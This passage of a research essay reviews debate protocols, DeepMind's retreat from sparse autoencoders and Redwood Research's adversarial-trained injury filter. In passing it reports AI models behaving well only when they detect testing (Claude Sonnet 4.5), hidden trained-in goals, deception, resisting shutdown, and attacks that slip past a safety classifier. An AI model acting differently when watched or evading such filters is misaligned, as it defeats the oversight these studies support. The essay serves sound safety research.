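In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues replaced the complicated scoring with a simpler game and proved a limit on what any game of this kind could achieve. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she also states which of them are true. If Bob first finds that the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

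Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and the judge will accept a majority. If the true share is below half, Alice must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking one of those at random. The rules don't allow Alice to rely on only 50 papers out of 99, because a single false one could decide the question and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

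Li and colleagues measure fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which the corrected 2025 paper shows to be equivalent to stability. Call it ρ again. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority. For a claim that needs all of its subclaims to be true, it equals the number of subclaims. If the argument divides d times, and no division is more fragile than ρ, then whenever Alice's answer is wrong,

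probability that Alice loses ≥ 1/ρ^d

An argument that divides into 99 subclaims three times over ends in 970,299 claims. If a two-thirds majority of the subclaims decides each claim, one run of the game has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. An argument that divides into ten necessary parts three times over ends in only 1,000 claims, but one run is guaranteed just a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a false answer. For arguments like this, the new protocol is no better than the random checks that failed in 2020.

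The new game still improves on prover-estimator debate for the same class of arguments. Its guarantee covers each individual question instead of an average over many. Each side's honest strategy also works against any opponent, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob had to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they have not tested it.

Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do substantially better under the same conditions. Even with help from an honest Bob and access to the whole argument, the judge needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d to reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano had written in 2020 that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small or robust enough for a random search to find its flaws. Li and colleagues proved something close to this, and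 their own protocol is a random search with well-chosen probabilities. The work that reopened debate has confirmed much of the earlier verdict, but it has also shown that robust arguments can be far larger than random checks of the whole argument would suggest.

Another group, Li and colleagues, removed the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a single AI system has to prove its answer to the judge interactively. They say this works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or when those judgements follow a particular algebraic pattern. The first condition is another form of robustness, and it is hard to imagine human opinions meeting the second.

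### How theorists get around a negative result

The obfuscated argument is a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides have limited computing power. Supporters of an approach usually respond to such counterexamples by narrowing the claim to exclude them, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did when they required stability. Whether the narrower claim is useful depends on what else it excludes. Li and colleagues defend the stability requirement by arguing that people should distrust an argument that combines many fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for social science but not for mathematics, where long and fragile proofs are normal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could have a computer check mathematical proofs and debate only the rest.

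An impossibility theorem is harder to get around because it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. It can do so only because it defines exactly what counts as a method, so anyone who wants to continue has to find something outside that definition. The lower bound of Li and colleagues treats human judgement as a black box that the protocol can query but not inspect. Complexity theorists have overcome a barrier of this kind before, by using the inner structure of a computation to prove that a judge with one untrusted prover can decide everything in PSPACE. Li and colleagues consider the same technique implausible here because it would require something like the source code of human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people might be enough.

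With a complexity barrier, a solution exists but seems to take too much computation to find. Such barriers often rest on an unproved belief. The RSA example would fail if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. Complexity barriers also describe how the required computation grows as problems get larger, so they may not matter at the size someone needs. A person who can check only ten steps can't check an argument of 1,000, but a model trained to imitate her could check them all. For larger arguments, researchers can change the task so that nobody has to do the part that takes too much computation, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did when they let Bob estimate how likely each subclaim was instead of finding the false one.

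## Why did Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability announced that it was moving effort away from sparse autoencoders, the method on which it had spent much of the previous year, after a much simpler tool did better on a practical task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Unlike the theorists who studied debate, researchers who look inside language models usually have no precise claim to refute, because nobody knows what a correct description of a model's inner workings would contain.

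### Two ways to read a model's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number, because a model seems to spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma models, includes one with about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. They often ask a language model to write a short label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

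Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. It takes the activations x, turns them into features, and tries to rebuild the original numbers from those features. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training in its basic form minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second adds a penalty, λ, for every active feature. If λ is small, the copy is accurate, but its features may mean nothing in particular. A large λ gives a short description that leaves a lot out. Researchers hope that for some λ in between, the description with the lowest total will use the model's own concepts, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

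A linear probe is simpler, but its user has to know in advance what to look for. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects prompts already labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on each, and finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

probability that the prompt is harmful = σ(w·x + b)

Here the function σ turns any number into a probability. A dense probe can put some weight on every activation. A sparse probe applies the same formula to a few of the autoencoder's features, so a person can read their labels and see what the probe relies on.

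### Why the team wanted a practical test

Many researchers had hoped that an autoencoder's features would be the true and complete set of concepts inside a model, which someone could then search for signs of deception or a hidden goal. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the March 2025 report, had put a lot of work into the method, but they had no true list of concepts to compare the features with. The features also had visible faults. Weak activations often seemed meaningless, and a general feature could oddly fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature had taken over.

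Researchers usually measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of active features. This measure was easy to improve, but nobody knew how accurate the copy had to be to be useful. Smith and colleagues therefore wanted a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with something as hard as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something possible that was not easy before. The task needed to have an objective score, matter to other people, and be one where autoencoders might plausibly have an advantage. Even a result close to the baseline would have encouraged the team, as long as the autoencoder reached it in a different way.

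This reasoning can go wrong if simple tools work on today's models but fail on later ones, where a more complicated tool would become valuable. A participant in the discussion of the report thought this plausible and still considered interpretability worthwhile for that reason. But the same argument could be used to defend any method after any disappointing result, so it can't justify a large investment by itself.

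### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with about nine billion parameters. Smith and colleagues expected a dense probe to do better on prompts like those it had trained on, because it learns from labelled examples and an autoencoder does not. They were more interested in out-of-distribution prompts, which differ systematically from the training examples. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would ignore these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

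The team had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another, and the out-of-distribution test used different collections. The team also added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Four kinds appeared in training, and two more appeared only in the out-of-distribution test. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words, so a probe that only reacted to alarming vocabulary would misclassify them. The out-of-distribution test used new tasks of this sort, such as giving synonyms of the key words.

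The dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Probes on a single autoencoder feature did much worse than dense probes and could not fit the training set. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that sparse probes needed about 20 features to fit it, although in their detailed results five features closed most of the gap. On familiar prompts, these sparse probes were nearly as good as the dense ones. On unfamiliar prompts they were clearly worse, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

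One possible explanation was that the team had used the wrong autoencoders. It had trained them on the chat model's activations while the model read ordinary text, so the training data might not have included what the model does in a conversation. The team tried training new autoencoders on chats and fine-tuning the old ones, or training them a little further, on the same kind of data. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Neither resetting some of the features before fine-tuning nor adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made a significant difference. These attempts make bad execution a less likely explanation, though the team admitted that its measurements might have been too noisy to reveal small improvements.

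Another test suggested that the autoencoder was losing information about harmful intent, and that the loss mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned autoencoder. On familiar prompts, the difference was below 0.003.

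The task could show whether autoencoders came close to linear probes, but not whether they were better, because a score above 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. A reader also objected that a linear probe is almost by definition the best tool for finding a concept that people have defined and labelled. The model might represent harmful intent slightly differently from how people define it, and an autoencoder that found the model's version would score lower than a probe trained on the human one. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoder features could predict what the model would do next, such as refuse a request. That would be a better test of whether autoencoders reveal a model's internal reasoning, but catching harmful requests requires the human definition of harmful intent.

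The team had become less sure of its prediction. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether harmful intent was too complicated to express with a few basic concepts, whether the autoencoder had learned the right concepts badly or missed some, or whether it had represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were partly true. A better autoencoder might have won the comparison if the problem was poor learning, but even a perfect one would have lost if harmful intent cannot be expressed in a few concepts.

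### A flaw in the training data

The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, although the team had not set out to test this use. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team found other formatting differences the same way and removed them before the final comparison.

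Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem if they had only used linear probes and hadn't read the data by hand. The discovery also made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the dense probes were then trained on data that the autoencoders had helped to clean. With the original data, the dense probes would probably have learned some of the accidental patterns and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts. But the team thought simpler methods might have found the same flaws, because a parallel study had done so with linear probes.

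### Promising results that faded

That study came from two researchers at MIT and their colleagues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each of which asked a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They expected autoencoders to be most helpful when a good probe was hard to train, and so tested four difficult conditions:

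- very little training data, down to two examples;
- very unequal numbers of yes and no examples;
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples;
- test examples that differed from the training ones, for instance because they were in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who already has five standard methods, chooses among them using validation data, and then measures the chosen method on separate test data. They repeated the process with autoencoder probes added to the choices. If autoencoders were useful, the test results should improve. Comparing many autoencoder probes and reporting the best one would have exaggerated their value, because with enough attempts one of them will do well by luck.

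Under ordinary conditions, the imaginary researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. There was no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. This way of choosing could not work when the validation data were misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, on data with wrong labels and on changed test examples. The autoencoder probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on the changed examples.

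One of these failures had a clear cause. A single feature could be used to detect whether an English sentence mentioned a living room, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then gave the model the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its label was accurate for English text, but the feature tracked an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. A probe built on readable features can therefore also depend on accidental patterns, and researchers may not be able to detect this from the labels.

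Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. The Anthropic researchers had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni's team had used only its value at the last token (a word or part of a word). When the team applied Anthropic's method to 60 of its datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. After the team added a stronger baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

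The researchers later reproduced two other autoencoder successes with ordinary logistic regression. In the first, an autoencoder feature seemed to show that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, and a vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In the second, the researchers used a feature to find that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They concluded that the apparent advantages of autoencoders were illusory.

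That conclusion is a little too strong for the researchers' own evidence. The 8.7% win rate is still about four times the original 2.2%. On the mislabeled grammar sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than the standard probe, even though both had helped to expose the problem. The researchers first found both flaws by looking at features, then went back to simpler methods once they knew what to look for. They acknowledged that a standard probe can identify only the most important pattern, while an autoencoder can point to several separate ones.

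### From one result to a change of plan

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The results came from one task, perhaps a badly chosen one, and the team had found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much weight to give a single success or failure. They changed course because other groups were getting similar results. Besides the study of 113 datasets, they cited work showing that autoencoders did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research had just found that linear probes were also better than autoencoders at detecting deception.

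Smith and colleagues had also found some successes. In one study, autoencoder features beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. But they thought such cases were mostly narrow or contrived, and argued that convincing examples should not be so hard to find if autoencoders were a big step forward. This inference is reasonable because the method had attracted so much effort, and it is stronger than an inference from any single failure.

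The studies were not fully independent of each other. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member, also co-wrote the study of 113 datasets. Arthur Conmy, another member, co-wrote the paper on removing dangerous knowledge. These researchers may have favoured similar tasks and made similar mistakes across the studies. But they had helped build and release the autoencoders they were testing, so they had more reason than most to hope for good results.

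Smith and colleagues said that they were deprioritising fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment", and speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in them. They thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, but they did not call it useless or say that everyone should stop working on it. They found it extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. They pointed to a new training method that had substantially reduced the gaps in general features, and said they might return to autoencoders if someone made progress on the other main faults. In the meantime they would study how fine-tuning changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

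How much the news should have changed people's views depended on what they had hoped autoencoders would do. Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier, replied that he had never needed a complete and accurate account of a model. He treated the features as rough clusters loosely connected to what the model was doing, and thought they could still be useful. But he accepted that many others had wanted autoencoders as a step towards a full inventory of a model's concepts, and that they probably had to revise their views a lot.

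Marks also thought the team was overlooking an important use. In his bias experiment, he had no labelled data that separated gender from profession, so he could not have trained a probe to find and remove gender. With the autoencoder, he could read the features' labels and switch off those related to gender. He conceded that a simple method based on deleting words had since worked well on the same task, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on a harder task.

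### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team extended its conclusion about autoencoders to most of its earlier programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. The paper advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new methods only when those fail. It also said they should normally move on if two weeks of free exploration had produced nothing that could be tested.

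Google DeepMind criticized itself more harshly than it had in March, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by aiming for accurate reconstruction with few features. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper made sparse autoencoders popular, the team learned little about whether they could provide a readable account of a model's activity. It learned far more from practical tasks, and doubted that it could have reached its verdict with any confidence without those tasks.

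Google DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it did. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments on suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to Google DeepMind, researchers did this by subtracting a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most successful vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, although DeepMind's researchers said that a year earlier they would have expected them to make this easier.

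The example supports the advice to try simple methods more strongly than it supports organising research around tasks. According to the same document, the Anthropic work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Google DeepMind replied that his team can explore more freely than most because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models that nobody else has examined.

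### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how each project will be useful within ten years discourages them. Newton and Darwin, he wrote, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah, who had contributed to the March report, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could be enough to avert a catastrophe. Ngo later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the other safety work he was criticising. The examples of Newton and Darwin have the same weakness as those of the theorists who cite Einstein, since they don't show how often curiosity led nowhere.

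David Bau, an interpretability researcher, also responded to the new approach at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability that month. Bau (2025) compared the present moment in his field to the seventeenth-century upheaval in the glassmaking workshops of Murano, an island in Venice, in *In Defense of Curiosity*. The DeepMind team disagreed with him about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. It wanted some to continue, but thought that researchers' own tastes already produced more than enough of it.

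Tasks can also mislead because people who work hard to raise a score tend to find ways that have nothing to do with its original purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, identifies this as the main risk in the new approach. Google DeepMind had given the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. The team's answer was to keep checking whether a task still tracked the larger goal, but this requires the kind of judgement that the tasks were supposed to support.

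Judging projects by their performance on tasks could also hold back understanding. Analysing a model's internals takes more time and computation than prompting it, so researchers may stop a project that scores no higher than a clever prompt, even if it explained something real about the model that others could have built on. Google DeepMind tried to prevent this by letting a correct prediction count as a task. For instance, a researcher who claims to know why a model resists being shut down can predict which small change to the prompt will make it comply. This protects explanations that lead to quick predictions, but not slow foundational work that other explanations might need.

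*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends that slow work. He compares full understanding to watching a program run in a debugger, rather than adding print statements and guessing from the output. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. He argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature with a simulation based on its written explanation and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also disable everything outside the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

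As evidence of progress, he compares his team's work with a well-known result from 2022, in which researchers explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

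A sceptical reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model contradicted it. The reader saw no reason to call "full understanding" ambitious if it only meant better answers than other methods give. But the reader liked most of the research, wanted it to continue, and suspected that the two sides might not disagree much about what to do. They still disagree about how long a project should run before it has to do something useful, as Altair and his critics did.

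### New autoencoders and new tests

Shortly after the December announcement, the same DeepMind team published another large set of autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to the largest, at 27 billion parameters. The team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hoped that others would find them useful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained the release in their technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, as a response to "a surge of recent work" that used autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

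This was a considerable effort for a method the team had moved away from, but it fits what the team had said about keeping autoencoders as a tool in its March report. The new autoencoders use some of the improvements discussed there, including a type of training penalty that had removed most of the features that are active too often and seem to mean nothing. The penalty had worked in the researchers' first tests, but they had not tried it on tasks such as probing and weren't sure it was an improvement overall. Google DeepMind also used the training method that reduces gaps in general features.

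Anthropic has continued to use sparse autoencoders to examine its models before release. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists autoencoder features among the "practical tools" Anthropic used to investigate the model's behaviour. Anthropic used them again on Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April as its most capable model so far. Investigators looked for the features that most influenced the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that investigation, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

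These audits support the more favourable part of DeepMind's conclusion, that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can't train a probe for a behaviour they haven't thought of. The audits are weaker evidence that autoencoders do this better than other tools, because companies don't normally repeat an audit without one of their methods to see what they would have missed.

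*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also raises doubts about how much autoencoders learn at all. The researchers fixed part of each autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. Probes built on five features from these partly random versions performed within 3 to 8% of probes built on fully trained ones. Another version, whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, reconstructed the model's activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. This supports DeepMind's complaint about its 2024 work, because a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that the features correspond to anything in the model.

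*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether the six benchmarks in a standard collection can distinguish a Gemma Scope autoencoder from a random projection, which mixes the activations in arbitrary ways. The researchers adjusted the projection so that it had the same number of active features as the autoencoder. It scored much lower than the autoencoder on all six benchmarks, but it still scored about 0.74 on a test of sparse probing, which a casual reader might take for a weak but meaningful result. The exact figure could change, because the researchers used only three of that test's eight usual datasets to save computation.

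Neither study measured how well autoencoders help people discover something unexpected, which is the use DeepMind still recommends. The closest thing to a controlled test is an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. Google DeepMind counts this among the successes of autoencoders and praises the exercise as a test of understanding. It also points out that the investigators had access to documents that included some of the obviously suspicious ones used to train the model, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. There would be no such documents if a model had picked up its goal by accident.

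## When does a failed project count against the approach itself?

A project can fail because its approach is unsound or because the researchers made mistakes in carrying it out, and the results may look the same. DeepMind could at least compare autoencoders with a baseline, whereas MIRI in 2020 could not tell whether its implementation, its domain or its theory was at fault. In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that started in 2021, had to judge its own failure to build a filter that would never let through a story in which somebody gets hurt. Redwood published its data, its methods and a list of its mistakes, so outsiders can estimate how much the failure counts against the idea behind the project.

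### A filter that should never miss

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked Ziegler, who led the project, how it related to alignment. Ziegler divided the problem into two parts. First, people may be unable to tell whether a powerful system has acted well. Second, even a perfect judge would probably be too slow and expensive to check every action once the system is in use, and a single bad action could be irreversible, so good average performance isn't enough. Redwood was working on the second part.

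Its method was adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that a model handles especially badly, add them to the training data with the right answers, retrain the model, and repeat the search. Random examples seldom include rare failures, so ordinary training may leave them uncorrected. If the search covers enough of the ways the model can fail, training should remove the failures before anyone relies on the model.

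*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this on fan fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise. If the estimate was too high, the first model wrote new sentences until one had a low enough estimate.

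Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2021) called the problem "genuinely interesting" before there were any results, and pointed out that a ban on characters speaking aloud would have served about as well. But Redwood wanted a rule that only people could apply, because nobody is likely to write a program that recognises every catastrophe a future AI might cause. This made the task more realistic, but people had to label every example.

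A filter that rejects everything never lets violence through, so Redwood also had to show that filtering did not make the stories worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* described this as the question of whether the nonviolent version would write equally good stories.

The team collected failures in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier. Then GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. Finally, contractors rewrote existing violent passages with software that helped them find changes that would make the classifier miss the violence. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had collected so far.

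### The encouraging first account

Redwood's first blog post about the results, in May 2022, presented them as progress. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and Redwood estimated that filtering reduced this to 0.002%. The filter rejected more than half of the sentences the language model proposed, yet human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Contractors using the software had needed 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier, and now needed 26.

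Adversarial training had little or nothing to do with the fall from 2.4% to 0.002%, the most impressive of these numbers. The original classifier, which was trained on none of the contractors' attacks, already brought the figure down to an estimated 0.003%, because Redwood had set its threshold to reject any sentence with even a slight chance of containing an injury. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training improved on this, since the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages. Readers who discussed the post had trouble separating the effect of the strict threshold from the effect of the training.

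Adversarial training did double the time needed to find a failure with software help, from 13 to 26 minutes. One reader said he had hoped for a method that would make it impossible for an unaided person to find a failure, and that only doubling the time suggested the techniques had not substantially improved robustness. A Redwood researcher replied that he had hoped for more too, but that the classifier was quite robust by the standards of the field. He guessed that someone without the software would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

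The post also made the software look much more powerful than it was. Redwood calculated that finding one failure by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the software could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the software would also do far better than random labelling, since they would be looking for failures on purpose. Redwood then compared contractors with and without the software. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier without the software and 13 minutes with it. For the final classifier, the times were 44 and 26 minutes. Redwood summarised this as a doubling of speed, though the averages show speedups of about 1.5 and 1.7 times. Most of the thousandfold saving had come from using people who were trying to find failures.

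Even the main result changed slightly between versions. In the conference abstract, Ziegler and colleagues say adversarial training tripled the time contractors needed without the software. A later version reports an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.5.

### The correction

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a much less favourable account. The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, but fell "well short of that target". They still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had not made them less frequent.

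Some of the remaining failures were obvious. After finishing the paper, a team member used the software to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough for the filter to accept it. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

The team member had written the final sentence himself, and the story-writing model might never have produced anything like it. Redwood allowed this on purpose. Ziegler reasoned that a future AI trying to get something past a filter would not limit itself to its usual style. By that standard, the example was a real failure. It also showed that the contractors' attacks had made the classifier look better than it was. Ziegler and colleagues had reported that the injuries in successful attacks became less blatant after adversarial training, but that finding was based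 on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

The correction also reported that the classifier had learned little from the attacks, because Redwood's models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team tested the classifier with a 50% threshold on attacks kept out of training. It classified over 99% of the passages as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the similar passages in the training data as injurious. The project's very strict threshold had partly hidden this weakness.

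Redwood gave three main explanations for its failure. First, contractors looked for passages with the lowest possible scores, which encouraged them to write ambiguous ones. In a typical example, a character only hints that the person she is talking to cut someone's throat the day before. Training on such cases gave the classifier little opportunity to learn about injuries such as exploding eyes. Second, the team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the software, so contractors could keep repeating tactics that worked. Third, the task made it easy to fail through ignorance. A small model may miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas the disasters Redwood feared would require an AI to understand very well what it was doing.

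In the interview, about a month before the correction, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said the definition of injury was too broad. He thought Redwood should have counted only clear injuries as catastrophes and trained the classifier to reject a wider range of doubtful cases, as a safety margin.

He also described a simpler mistake. Someone had sorted the stories alphabetically before taking the first part of the collection, so the story-writing model learned mostly from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. By the time the team noticed, it had already collected a lot of data with that model, so it decided not to start again. The sorting mistake may have made the tests less varied, but it doesn't explain or excuse the classifier's failure to notice an exploding eye.

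### What Redwood admitted

Redwood wrote that its first post had been "too positive" and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It added a notice to the post so that anyone who followed an old link would see the correction. The correction mattered because most of the individual numbers in the post were right. A reader could have checked them all and still thought too highly of the method, because the post put a large effect of the threshold beside a small effect of the training and compared the software with random sampling. One reader later praised the team for saying "oops" and thought it had not made a similar mistake since.

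Redwood also admitted that it had not demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. It claimed only to have evidence that people should not expect robustness to come "easily", meaning even when they make lots of mistakes. This is also unusual, because a team that has just admitted failure may be tempted to claim that it has at least shown that others need not try the approach.

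Admitting that the post was too positive could only hurt Redwood's reputation, so there is little reason to doubt that the admission was sincere. But blaming the execution let the team keep working on an approach it still considered one of the most promising. Redwood supported this explanation by identifying specific faults, some serious enough to explain much of the failure, but it labelled its account of what might work "informed speculation". It had not yet shown that a larger model, more frequent updates or more blatant examples would have changed the result.

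One part of the diagnosis also counts slightly against the approach. Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks and to be cautious whenever it saw them, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. More rounds of training might have forced the contractors to write passages without such signs. But Redwood expected the same difficulty with much more advanced systems, which could learn to resist only the attacks their trainers can devise. Adversarial training in general has this weakness, which careful execution can reduce but may not remove.

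### Was the failure predictable?

In 2023, a group of anonymous critics argued that Redwood's failure should have surprised nobody. Machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, yet on a standard test the best ones still misclassified more than half the images once an attacker had made barely visible changes. Redwood's problem was even harder because attackers could write anything. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of this research and talking to experts in the field.

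A machine-learning professor who advised Redwood replied that one could tell a similar story about any ambitious project that failed. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the project badly, mainly by taking too long to realise that its methods were not working. It had also pursued two ambitious goals at once by allowing unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. He would have started with the simplest possible version of the unrestricted-attack goal.

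The critics replied that they had no objection to the choice of problem either, but that Redwood had brought no new idea to a problem on which many others had failed. So both sides ended up blaming execution. The critics counted preparation as part of execution, while the adviser worried that too much reading could put researchers off good ideas. He was defending people he had worked with, but he also criticized them.

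Other readers disputed the comparison with images. One thought it was more relevant to look at research on text classifiers, including work at Meta in which people deliberately wrote difficult examples. A member of Redwood's team replied that he had fooled one of Meta's classifiers by hand in about ten minutes but had needed the software to fool Redwood's. The two classifiers did different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that Redwood had done better.

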